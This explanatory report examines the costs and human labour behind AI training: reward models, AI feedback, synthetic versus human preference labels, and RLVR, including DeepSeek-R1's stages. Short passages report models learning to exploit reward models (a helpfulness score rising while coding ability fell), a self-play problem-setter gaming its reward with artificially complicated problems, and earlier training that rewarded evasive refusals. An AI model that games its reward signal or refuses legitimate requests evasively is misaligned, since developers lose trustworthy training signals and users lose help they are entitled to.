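Any saving depends on the reward model's scores being right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best average in mid-2025 was 84.1%, from a Skywork model. It scored 98.4% at spotting answers that stayed on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. For many tasks of the last two kinds, a program can check the answer directly.

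Newer benchmarks test for narrower weaknesses, including errors in long documents, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which answer suits a particular user. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored at most 76% in any subject area. More labels from the general public may not help much with this task, since they record what people like on average.

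A reward model with a high benchmark score may still train a language model poorly. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the two models come from different model families. A developer that switches to another base model may therefore have to replace its reward model, but it can keep the labels. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models, some from Llama and some from Qwen, on the same 26 million pairs.

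### When new labels are still necessary

Old labels are least useful when the answers or the task have changed. *Rufus-Air* shows the effect of a changed task on a small scale. Its borrowed reward model struggled to score answers consistently on the broader and more complex instructions in HelpSteer3, so the recipe used simpler prompts from HH-RLHF instead. A developer that needed the harder tasks would have had to find a better reward model or pay for labels on those tasks.

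The developer with 20,000 comparisons faces the first problem if it keeps improving its model. Suppose it does five more training runs of the same size and buys 5,000 comparisons of the latest model's answers before each one. By the end, its reward models have scored 2.88 million answers using 45,000 comparisons, or 64 answers per comparison instead of 24, but annotators have worked 4,500 hours instead of 2,000.

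## Replacing human labels with labels from other models

The developer in that example bought 25,000 extra comparisons because its model kept changing. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, so annotators work no extra hours.

### How a model labels a pair of answers

In the earlier example of two lease summaries, only the drier one mentions the early-exit penalty. To label the pair, the developer gives a judge model the lease, both summaries and a written principle, such as "choose the summary that would better warn a tenant about costs", and asks for a 1 or a 2. The probabilities that the judge gives to these two tokens show how strongly it favours each summary. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the developer asks again with the order swapped and averages the results. If the drier summary gets 70% the first time and 60% the second, the label is 65%.

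An annotator's choice is all or nothing, while this label is a probability p. The reward model's loss becomes:

Loss = −[p × log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) × log σ(−Δ)]

Here Δ is the drier summary's lead in score. With p = 1 the formula is the same as the one for human choices, and a bigger lead always lowers the loss. With p = 0.65 the loss is lowest at a lead of 0.62, so the reward model also learns that the choice was close. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

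### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time under a randomly chosen principle. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose between them under another randomly chosen principle.

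This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. At six minutes each, human annotators would have needed about 18,000 hours. But the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) then made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the results, and they preferred the new assistant to one trained on human labels about harm.

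The comparison was uneven because the rival model had learned from human labels made under instructions that Anthropic no longer wanted. When Anthropic collected those labels, it had asked only which answer was less harmful, and annotators had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections. This change is also a good argument for AI feedback, because a developer that changes its mind can rewrite a principle and run the judge again, whereas with human feedback it would have to collect new labels.

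### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of label directly, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The Google team trained small PaLM 2 models on existing sets of answer pairs, once with the original human labels and once with labels from a much larger PaLM 2. People then judged the results.

| Test | AI feedback | Human feedback |
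|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

On the first two tasks, the differences were not statistically significant, and people who compared the two models side by side preferred each about equally often. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone.

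The large judge agreed with human choices on 78% of the summary pairs, and the smallest agreed on 63%. People agree with one another on 73 to 77% of such pairs, but this comparison overstates how well the judge did, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had a strong preference. People still preferred the model trained on the smallest judge's labels to the model before that training 68% of the time, perhaps because many of the judge's mistakes cancelled out.

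Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post by Sarr (2025), says they priced human labels at $0.67 per comparison. Lee and colleagues used the same number of each kind, but a developer with a fixed budget could buy at least ten times as many AI labels as human ones.

### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) held the budget constant instead of the number of labels. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on helpful conversation and summarisation. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then DPO on the preference pairs.

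The human data for conversation came from HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. The human data for summarisation came from TL;DR, in which OpenAI's annotators had compared summaries of Reddit posts. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote conversations and posts as randomly chosen personas, with two candidate answers or summaries for each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the majority verdict became the label. After filtering, about 105,000 conversation pairs and 110,000 summary pairs remained.

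Banerjee and colleagues priced a human pair at $1.30. They took this from an earlier Anthropic project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. For synthetic pairs they added up the computing charges:

Conversation: $1,068 / 105,128 pairs = $0.0102 each

Summarisation: $2,124 / 109,639 pairs = $0.0194 each

A human-labelled conversation pair cost $1.30 and a synthetic one $0.0102, so one human pair cost as much as about 130 synthetic pairs. For summaries the ratio was 67. Judging accounted for more than 98% of the synthetic cost because it used 32 votes per pair. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on conversations, so a developer willing to accept a few more errors could buy conversation pairs for about $0.0005 each, which would raise the ratio to around 2,800.

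| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested |

The measure of quality was the win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the win rate levelled off or, for Olmo, declined. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on conversation fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

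By contrast, human data from HelpSteer3 made little difference at budgets up to $1,000, which bought only a few hundred pairs. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and small amounts made results worse. Qwen's win rate was 41% before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 52% after training on 10,000.

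The type of human data also mattered a lot. Models performed worse after training on SHP than before it, and cleaning the data didn't fix this. SHP's labels come from Reddit scores, which depend on humour and early visibility as well as helpfulness, so SHP is weak evidence about the labels that instructed annotators can provide.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested mixtures of human and synthetic data, spending between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. Synthetic data was so much cheaper that even the 95% share bought only 9,500 human conversation pairs, against about 64,000 synthetic ones. Equal numbers would have required spending 99.2% on human data. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summaries, for example, won 52 to 56% of the time with mixed data, compared with 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. This result applies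 to pooling two datasets and doesn't rule out other ways of combining human and model labels, such as having people and models label different things, as in Constitutional AI, or collecting a few human labels where the judge is weak.

### How far the result can be trusted

Lee and colleagues had people judge the finished models, but Banerjee and colleagues used a model as the judge. They checked its judgments against those of two of the study's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On conversation, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. With so few comparisons, these figures have margins of error of 11 to 14 points. The synthetic labels also came from models, which may share preferences with the judge that people don't have.

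In summarisation especially, length could account for some of the gap. The judge's instructions made conciseness almost a requirement, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. However, a model trained on a mixture wrote even shorter summaries, and mixtures did not win.

The human price is an estimate of what it would cost to commission similar data today, not what anyone paid for these datasets. The $1.30 comes from a project in which workers held full conversations with a model and tried to provoke it, which is different work from choosing between two answers. For HelpSteer3, the price looks too low. At least three people judged each sample, so $1.30 leaves at most 43 cents per judgement. Reading a thousand words takes about four minutes, so the annotator would earn about $6.50 an hour, without counting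 the time spent writing an explanation. A realistic price would increase synthetic data's cost advantage. But using Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 reduces the ratio for conversation to 66. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern.

All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a single 8-billion-parameter model generated all the synthetic text. The early plateau may therefore reflect the limits of that model and its judge. A stronger generator might raise the plateau, or it might reach the same level and cost more.

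A developer with the strongest model also has no stronger one to copy. Lambert writes that synthetic data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale. He finds the case for synthetic preference data more mixed. Academic studies report similar results from human and synthetic preferences, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

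The $0.0102 also leaves out the cost of the human-made data from which the generator and the judge partly learned. It covers only the computing needed to run them. The size of the missing cost per pair depends on how widely developers reuse the judge. If the human data behind the judge cost $5 million, each pair's share would be half a cent over a billion labelled pairs, but 50 cents over ten million, which would remove most of the price advantage. A developer deciding what to buy next can use the low price, because the money for that data has already been spent, but the price doesn't show how much human labour a model depends on.

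### Prices and accuracy in other labelling work

Three studies from 2026 compare people and models on narrower tasks, where a researcher can check the labels more easily than preferences.

| Task | Human price per item | Model price per item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments | $0.083 | $0.001 | About 80 |
| Opinions in German restaurant reviews, self-hosted model | £0.41 (about $0.55) | $0.0025 at most | About 220 |
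| The same reviews at GPT-5.2 Pro prices | £0.41 (about $0.55) | $0.36 | 1.5 |
| Whether "they" is singular, generic or plural | $0.41, or $0.93 after discarding poor work | Not given | – |

The TikTok figures come from Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They paid six crowdworkers to label 5,000 comments and had GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 in their pool for $28. They then trained four small language models to detect hostility. With 3,800 labels from each source, the models trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels except those reserved for testing, three of the four models did better than with the 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the labelling cost.

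The restaurant study, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to models. On the easier task, which was to say whether a sentence was positive about the food, the service and so on, the source of the training labels made little difference. On the harder task, which also required marking the exact words that expressed the subject of the opinion, a fine-tuned Llama scored 71.5 with an expert's labels, 69.3 with students', 66.2 with a model's and 65.5 with crowdworkers'. A cheap model could therefore replace the crowdworkers on that task, but not the expert. AI labels aren't always cheap, since at the study's prices a top commercial model that reads and writes 10,000 tokens per sentence can cost nearly as much as three crowdworkers.

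In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups on pronouns in a set of Reddit comments. The best model, Kimi K3, was more accurate than nearly everyone. It got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the students and self-described language experts, though one student scored 95.7%. Hartmann had to disregard 23 of the 41 crowdworkers in the expert group, which more than doubled the price per usable answer. He gives no price for the models because, he argues, AI companies sell access at a loss and their fees leave out environmental costs.

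### Mistakes that more votes don't fix

As with human annotators, a majority vote removes a model judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. In the restaurant study, repeated runs of the same model agreed with one another 97% of the time on the easier task, far more often than the people did, but the model's labels were no more useful than theirs.

Some of these mistakes come from the form of the question. Position bias is worst in small judge models, according to Lee and colleagues, and swapping the order of the answers removes much of it. A preference for long answers is harder to remove, and human annotators often share it. Other mistakes depend on the subject. Every model set-up that Hakimi and colleagues tried marked too many comments about border control as hostile, apparently because border vocabulary often appears next to negative words. GPT-5.2 also marked too many comments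 of other kinds as hostile when it was asked one broad question. Splitting the question in two (does the comment mention immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively?) fixed most of those errors. The researchers first devised the split for their human annotators, who had also struggled with the broad question.

Training a detector on AI labels can make its errors harder to catch. Between 11 and 30% of the errors made by detectors trained on GPT-5.2's labels came with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2 to 14% for detectors trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore miss more of the errors from the detectors trained on AI labels. Hakimi and colleagues tested the detectors against human labels, and conclude that people remain essential for providing that standard.

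People's mistakes can also reveal problems in the instructions. Many of Hartmann's annotators labelled "they" as generic when it referred to "everyone", although he had instructed them to label it plural. He realised from their comments that his instructions were inconsistent, and revised them. The models had mostly followed the instructions as written. A developer that relies only on a judge model could easily apply a badly drafted principle to 100,000 pairs without anyone objecting.

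### Training on model output

Text from a single model is also less varied than text from many people. Even with random personas, Banerjee and colleagues' generator kept reusing a few stock openings, and their cleaning steps removed about half of its output. They suggest that each further example from the same generator and judge adds less new information, and that continued training on them can eventually make a model worse, as it did with Olmo.

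The damage can build up if each new model learns only from the output of the one before, a process known as model collapse. A simple statistical case shows why. Suppose answers vary in length along a bell curve, and each new model estimates the curve from n answers by the previous model, using the standard maximum-likelihood method. On average the estimated variance, a measure of spread, is slightly too small:

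Variance after k rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 answers per round, the variance falls by 1% each time, so 37% is left after 100 rounds. Unusual answers disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them. Language models are far more complicated than a bell curve. Developers also filter their data and usually add text from other sources, which slows or stops the loss of variety. But a developer that pays people for that text needs to know that people wrote it.

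### When paid workers use chatbots

Workers paid by the task earn more if a chatbot does the writing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) checked whether this was happening on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, within months of ChatGPT's release. They asked workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated, partly from keystroke records, how many had used a language model.

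Estimates since then vary widely. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people who answer academic questionnaires on Prolific, a similar marketplace for researchers. Nearly a third said they had used a chatbot for some of that work. In another series of surveys, with 250 participants, the share of answers written with a chatbot's help ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The people studied were mostly survey-takers, so rates among annotators who work for AI developers could be quite different.

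There is some evidence that detection works. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people. But the lead researcher works for Prolific, and the chatbots in the test filled in the whole survey. A person who reads the question and pastes in one chatbot-written paragraph is probably harder to catch. Vendors monitor workers' screens and typing to prevent this.

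When workers use chatbots undetected, the developer pays human prices for synthetic data. At the prices in the fixed-budget study, 10,000 human conversation pairs cost $13,000. If a chatbot produced 30% of them, the developer has spent $3,900 on 3,000 pairs that it could have generated itself for about $31, and each genuine human pair has cost $1.86 instead of $1.30.

The effect on testing may be more serious than the waste. Donhauser and colleagues banned outside help but could not rule out that some students or crowdworkers had used a chatbot. If annotators do this when labelling the examples that researchers use to check a judge model, some of the judge's apparent agreement with people is agreement with another model.

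## Rewards that a program can check

Labels from a judge model carry the judge's mistakes into training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this by using only tasks where a program can check the answer. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in 2024 with Tülu 3, which was rewarded for correct mathematics answers and for following checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as "dispensing with the need for human feedback", which is true of the scoring but not of the problems and answer keys.

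### One training step

Suppose a lease sets the rent at $1,200 a month and raises it by 3% each year. A developer asks the model for the monthly rent in the third year and stores the right answer, $1,273.08. The model writes eight solutions, each with its own working. A program compares the final figure in each one with the stored answer, and gives a reward of 1 to the two that match and 0 to the other six.

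Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, turns these rewards into a number for each solution, called its advantage:

Advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, which gives:

Correct solutions: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

Incorrect solutions: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

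Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the other six. The program checks only the final answer, so a sensible first step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it. Over many attempts, the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely. As in RLHF, a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy. The older algorithm behind InstructGPT trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

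If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the chance of this for a model that solves a problem with probability p and writes G answers:

Chance of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers to a problem, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is 10% when the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, 92% when it solves it 1% of the time, and 66% when it solves it 95% of the time. A problem is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't. As the model improves, it consistently solves more of the problems, and the developer has to find harder ones.

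### R1-Zero: no demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying this method directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model tried. The model, called R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that language models learn to exploit such reward models in long training runs.

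At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, while the average human competitor scores 37.8%. The solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

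DeepSeek reports that training went through the questions 1.6 times, or about 26 scored answers per question. The reward model in the earlier example scored 24 to 64 answers per human comparison, so an answer key doesn't necessarily produce more scored answers from each piece of human work. The answer key's advantage is that it stays just as accurate when the model's answers change.

### Why R1 needed people

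R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at tasks outside its training, such as open-ended requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages and published the scores of the intermediate versions.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | Precise instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
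| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of edited examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Verifiable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Verifiable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in Nature, describes in its supplement how people helped make the first set of examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and programs kept the ones that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used their edits as a guide to rewrite the rest, and people then checked its output. DeepSeek did this mainly for commercial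 reasons, because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's thoughts.

About 600,000 of the 800,000 later samples were reasoning answers written by the model that had passed a check by a program or, in some cases, by DeepSeek-V3. The other 200,000 covered subjects such as writing and translation and reused some of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these, a model wrote the reasoning and annotators checked its accuracy.

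The last stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged, and the safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

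All the work after R1-Zero added 1.9 points on AIME and 63 points on open-ended requests. The people DeepSeek employed therefore mattered mostly for readability and for tasks without an answer key.

### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming that a graphics processor (GPU) rents for $2 an hour.

| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
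| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

These costs cover only computing. The $10,000 for fine-tuning data works out at about 1.2 cents per sample, close to the price of a synthetic conversation pair in the fixed-budget study, which also excludes wages. The table doesn't include the researchers or the annotators who rewrote and checked the reasoning. The base model cost roughly another $6 million, according to Nature's news report on the paper. R1 is therefore good evidence that this kind of training needs little computing by industry standards, but we can't tell from its published cost how much DeepSeek spent on human work.

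### Who wrote the problems and the tests

The supplement also lists the reasoning problems, nearly all of which began as somebody's work.

| Input | Amount | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with answers | 26,000 | Authors of exams and competitions |
| Programming-contest problems | 17,000 | Contest authors |
| Software bugs with tests | 8,000 | Developers on GitHub |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 22,000 | Authors of science questions |
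| Logic problems | 15,000 | Puzzle authors, and programs that generate puzzles |
| Text for the base model | 14.8 trillion tokens | Authors of web pages and e-books |

The list may be incomplete. Training for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, at 1.6 passes through the data, implies about 208,000 different questions, more than twice as many as the list includes.

Some of the human work behind these rewards is easy to miss. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their official tests. It had a language model write programs that generate test cases, then checked those cases against contestants' past submissions. It used correct submissions to find invalid tests and incorrect ones to find tests that could catch a mistake.

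According to DeepSeek, the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select because its training text included so much mathematics and code, and therefore a great deal of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that DeepSeek has not published the training data.

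Few of these people were data workers. They wrote for students, contestants or colleagues, and schools, publishers and volunteers had already borne the cost. RLVR reduced paid labelling partly by drawing on this stock of problems. Developers save money this way only while the stock contains problems of the right difficulty, and many subjects never had such a stock. Building one can take months. AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps in which a model carries out tasks, and its creators reported that generating the data took five months of human effort, according to Liu and colleagues.

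### Problems that the model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove the human-written problems as well. Their model sets and solves its own programming puzzles. It writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Each puzzle hides one of these three parts, so the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python then runs the code to check the solution. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns whatever it receives, and say that the method would have worked without it.

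The model also earns a reward for setting useful puzzles. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the puzzle, and otherwise equals the share of attempts that fail. A puzzle that it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. The best comparison model trained on curated problems averaged 48.6. In mathematics alone, however, the new model scored 39.1, while one trained on 484,000 curated examples scored 45.8. When the researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on a curated mathematics set raised it to 20.5. Self-made puzzles can therefore compete with public problem collections, at least for small models that already program well. The "zero" in the title refers to training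 problems. People still wrote the text used to train the base model and the Python interpreter, and the researchers chose the types of puzzle.

*Explorer-Zero* extends the idea to tasks with many steps, including those in AppWorld. One model explores the apps, carries out a task and saves the state in which it leaves them. That state becomes the answer key for a second model, and the task must be possible because the first model completed it. The first model can also save states along the way as checkpoints, and the second model gets partial credit for reaching them. If a task has four checkpoints, a failed attempt that reaches three scores 0.75 and a failed attempt that reaches only one scores 0.25, so a group of attempts can provide a training signal even if they all fail.

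A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.65% for a model trained on human-written tasks. Training on human-written tasks after the self-made ones still helped. On all three simulated environments in the study, this sequence gave better results than training on the human-written tasks alone. The comparison between the two models leaves out the labour of building the apps, which both needed.

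Without safeguards, training a model on tasks it makes itself often breaks down. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested this kind of training on code puzzles and a small artificial language. Removing the filter that decides which self-made tasks enter training caused irreversible collapse, however the rewards were designed. Collapse came faster when the checker determined the problem-setter's reward but not the solver's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the link to a real check fails. A run can also stop being useful. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has nothing left to learn from its own tasks, further training amounts to imitating itself.

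### Training on a single problem

Training on very few human-written problems can also reduce the need for human work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training instead on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised the score to 75.2%.

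The result is stronger evidence about the base model than about the problem. Before this training, the model was already very likely to solve every step except the last, a cube root. Part of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. On one test question, for instance, the model before training repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer.

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues changed the stored answer, which in the original dataset is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

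| Stored answer | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong) | 57.0 |
| 929725 (wrong and absurd) | 64.4 |
| None; training only encouraged varied output | 63.4 |

About 70% of the improvement therefore occurred without any reward for correct answers. The effect was also much smaller in another model family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209.

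The researchers found a good problem by first training on the whole set and ranking the problems, but such careful selection wasn't essential, because many others gave gains of around 30 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects works better than a natural one. One problem may be enough to bring out skills that a base model already has, but it is unlikely to teach a subject that was missing from its training text.

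### Does RLVR add abilities?

Researchers dispute whether RLVR teaches models new abilities, and the answer affects what people will have to supply. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

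An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has more than doubled the ordinary score, but the model can no longer solve problem B. The base model solved it so rarely that training had few successes to reinforce.

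Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning were already within the range of what the base models could write, whereas training on a stronger model's answers extended that range.

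Three 2026 papers support parts of this view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* finds that a rising average score can hide problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves, though it tested only one model family on two benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes that training changes a model's output without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites earlier findings that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that starting Qwen3's answers with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

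*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that training can add new abilities. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including on a benchmark outside the training data. The overall pass@256 score can still fall because the model stops solving others. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

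*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes an explanation that could fit both sets of results. It argues that RLVR improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions that it couldn't produce before. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten in about one attempt in 1,000. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even though none of the steps is new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond the base model's abilities if the problems come in a suitable order.

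*LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models, but that at 32 billion parameters it mostly helps the model find right answers in fewer attempts.

If RLVR mainly brings out abilities a model already has, a developer that wants new ones needs more text, or demonstrations from people or stronger models. If RLVR builds new abilities out of simpler skills, the developer needs problems at every level of difficulty, each with a reliable check. Both cases require outside material, though a model may be able to write much more of it in the second.

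### Which fields have good checkers

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, software can check every step. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to train a 7-billion-parameter model on problems that it set itself. They argue that long runs of earlier methods of this kind stopped improving because the problem-setter learned to earn rewards with artificially complicated problems that taught the solver nothing. They added a guide that scores each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant to a list of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds, the small model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each.

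A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is worth proving. In this method, the guide assesses the theorem's worth against the list of targets.

Code is the other field where a program can easily check answers, although running tests on large software projects can be slow. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because of this delay. R1 scored only 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. The *Explorer-Zero* results suggest that simulated apps can become a third such field, since a program can compare the final state of a database with the intended one, but much professional work has no correct answer for a program to compare against.

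### When the checker is wrong

A program applies the same check every time, so it also repeats any mistake in that check. The sail experiment shows that a mistake does more harm when it rewards an answer the model can find and repeat. The absurd answer, 929725, did little harm because the model almost never produced it and so earned no reward. The answer 4 did more harm because the model sometimes wrote it, and training then made it write 4 more often.

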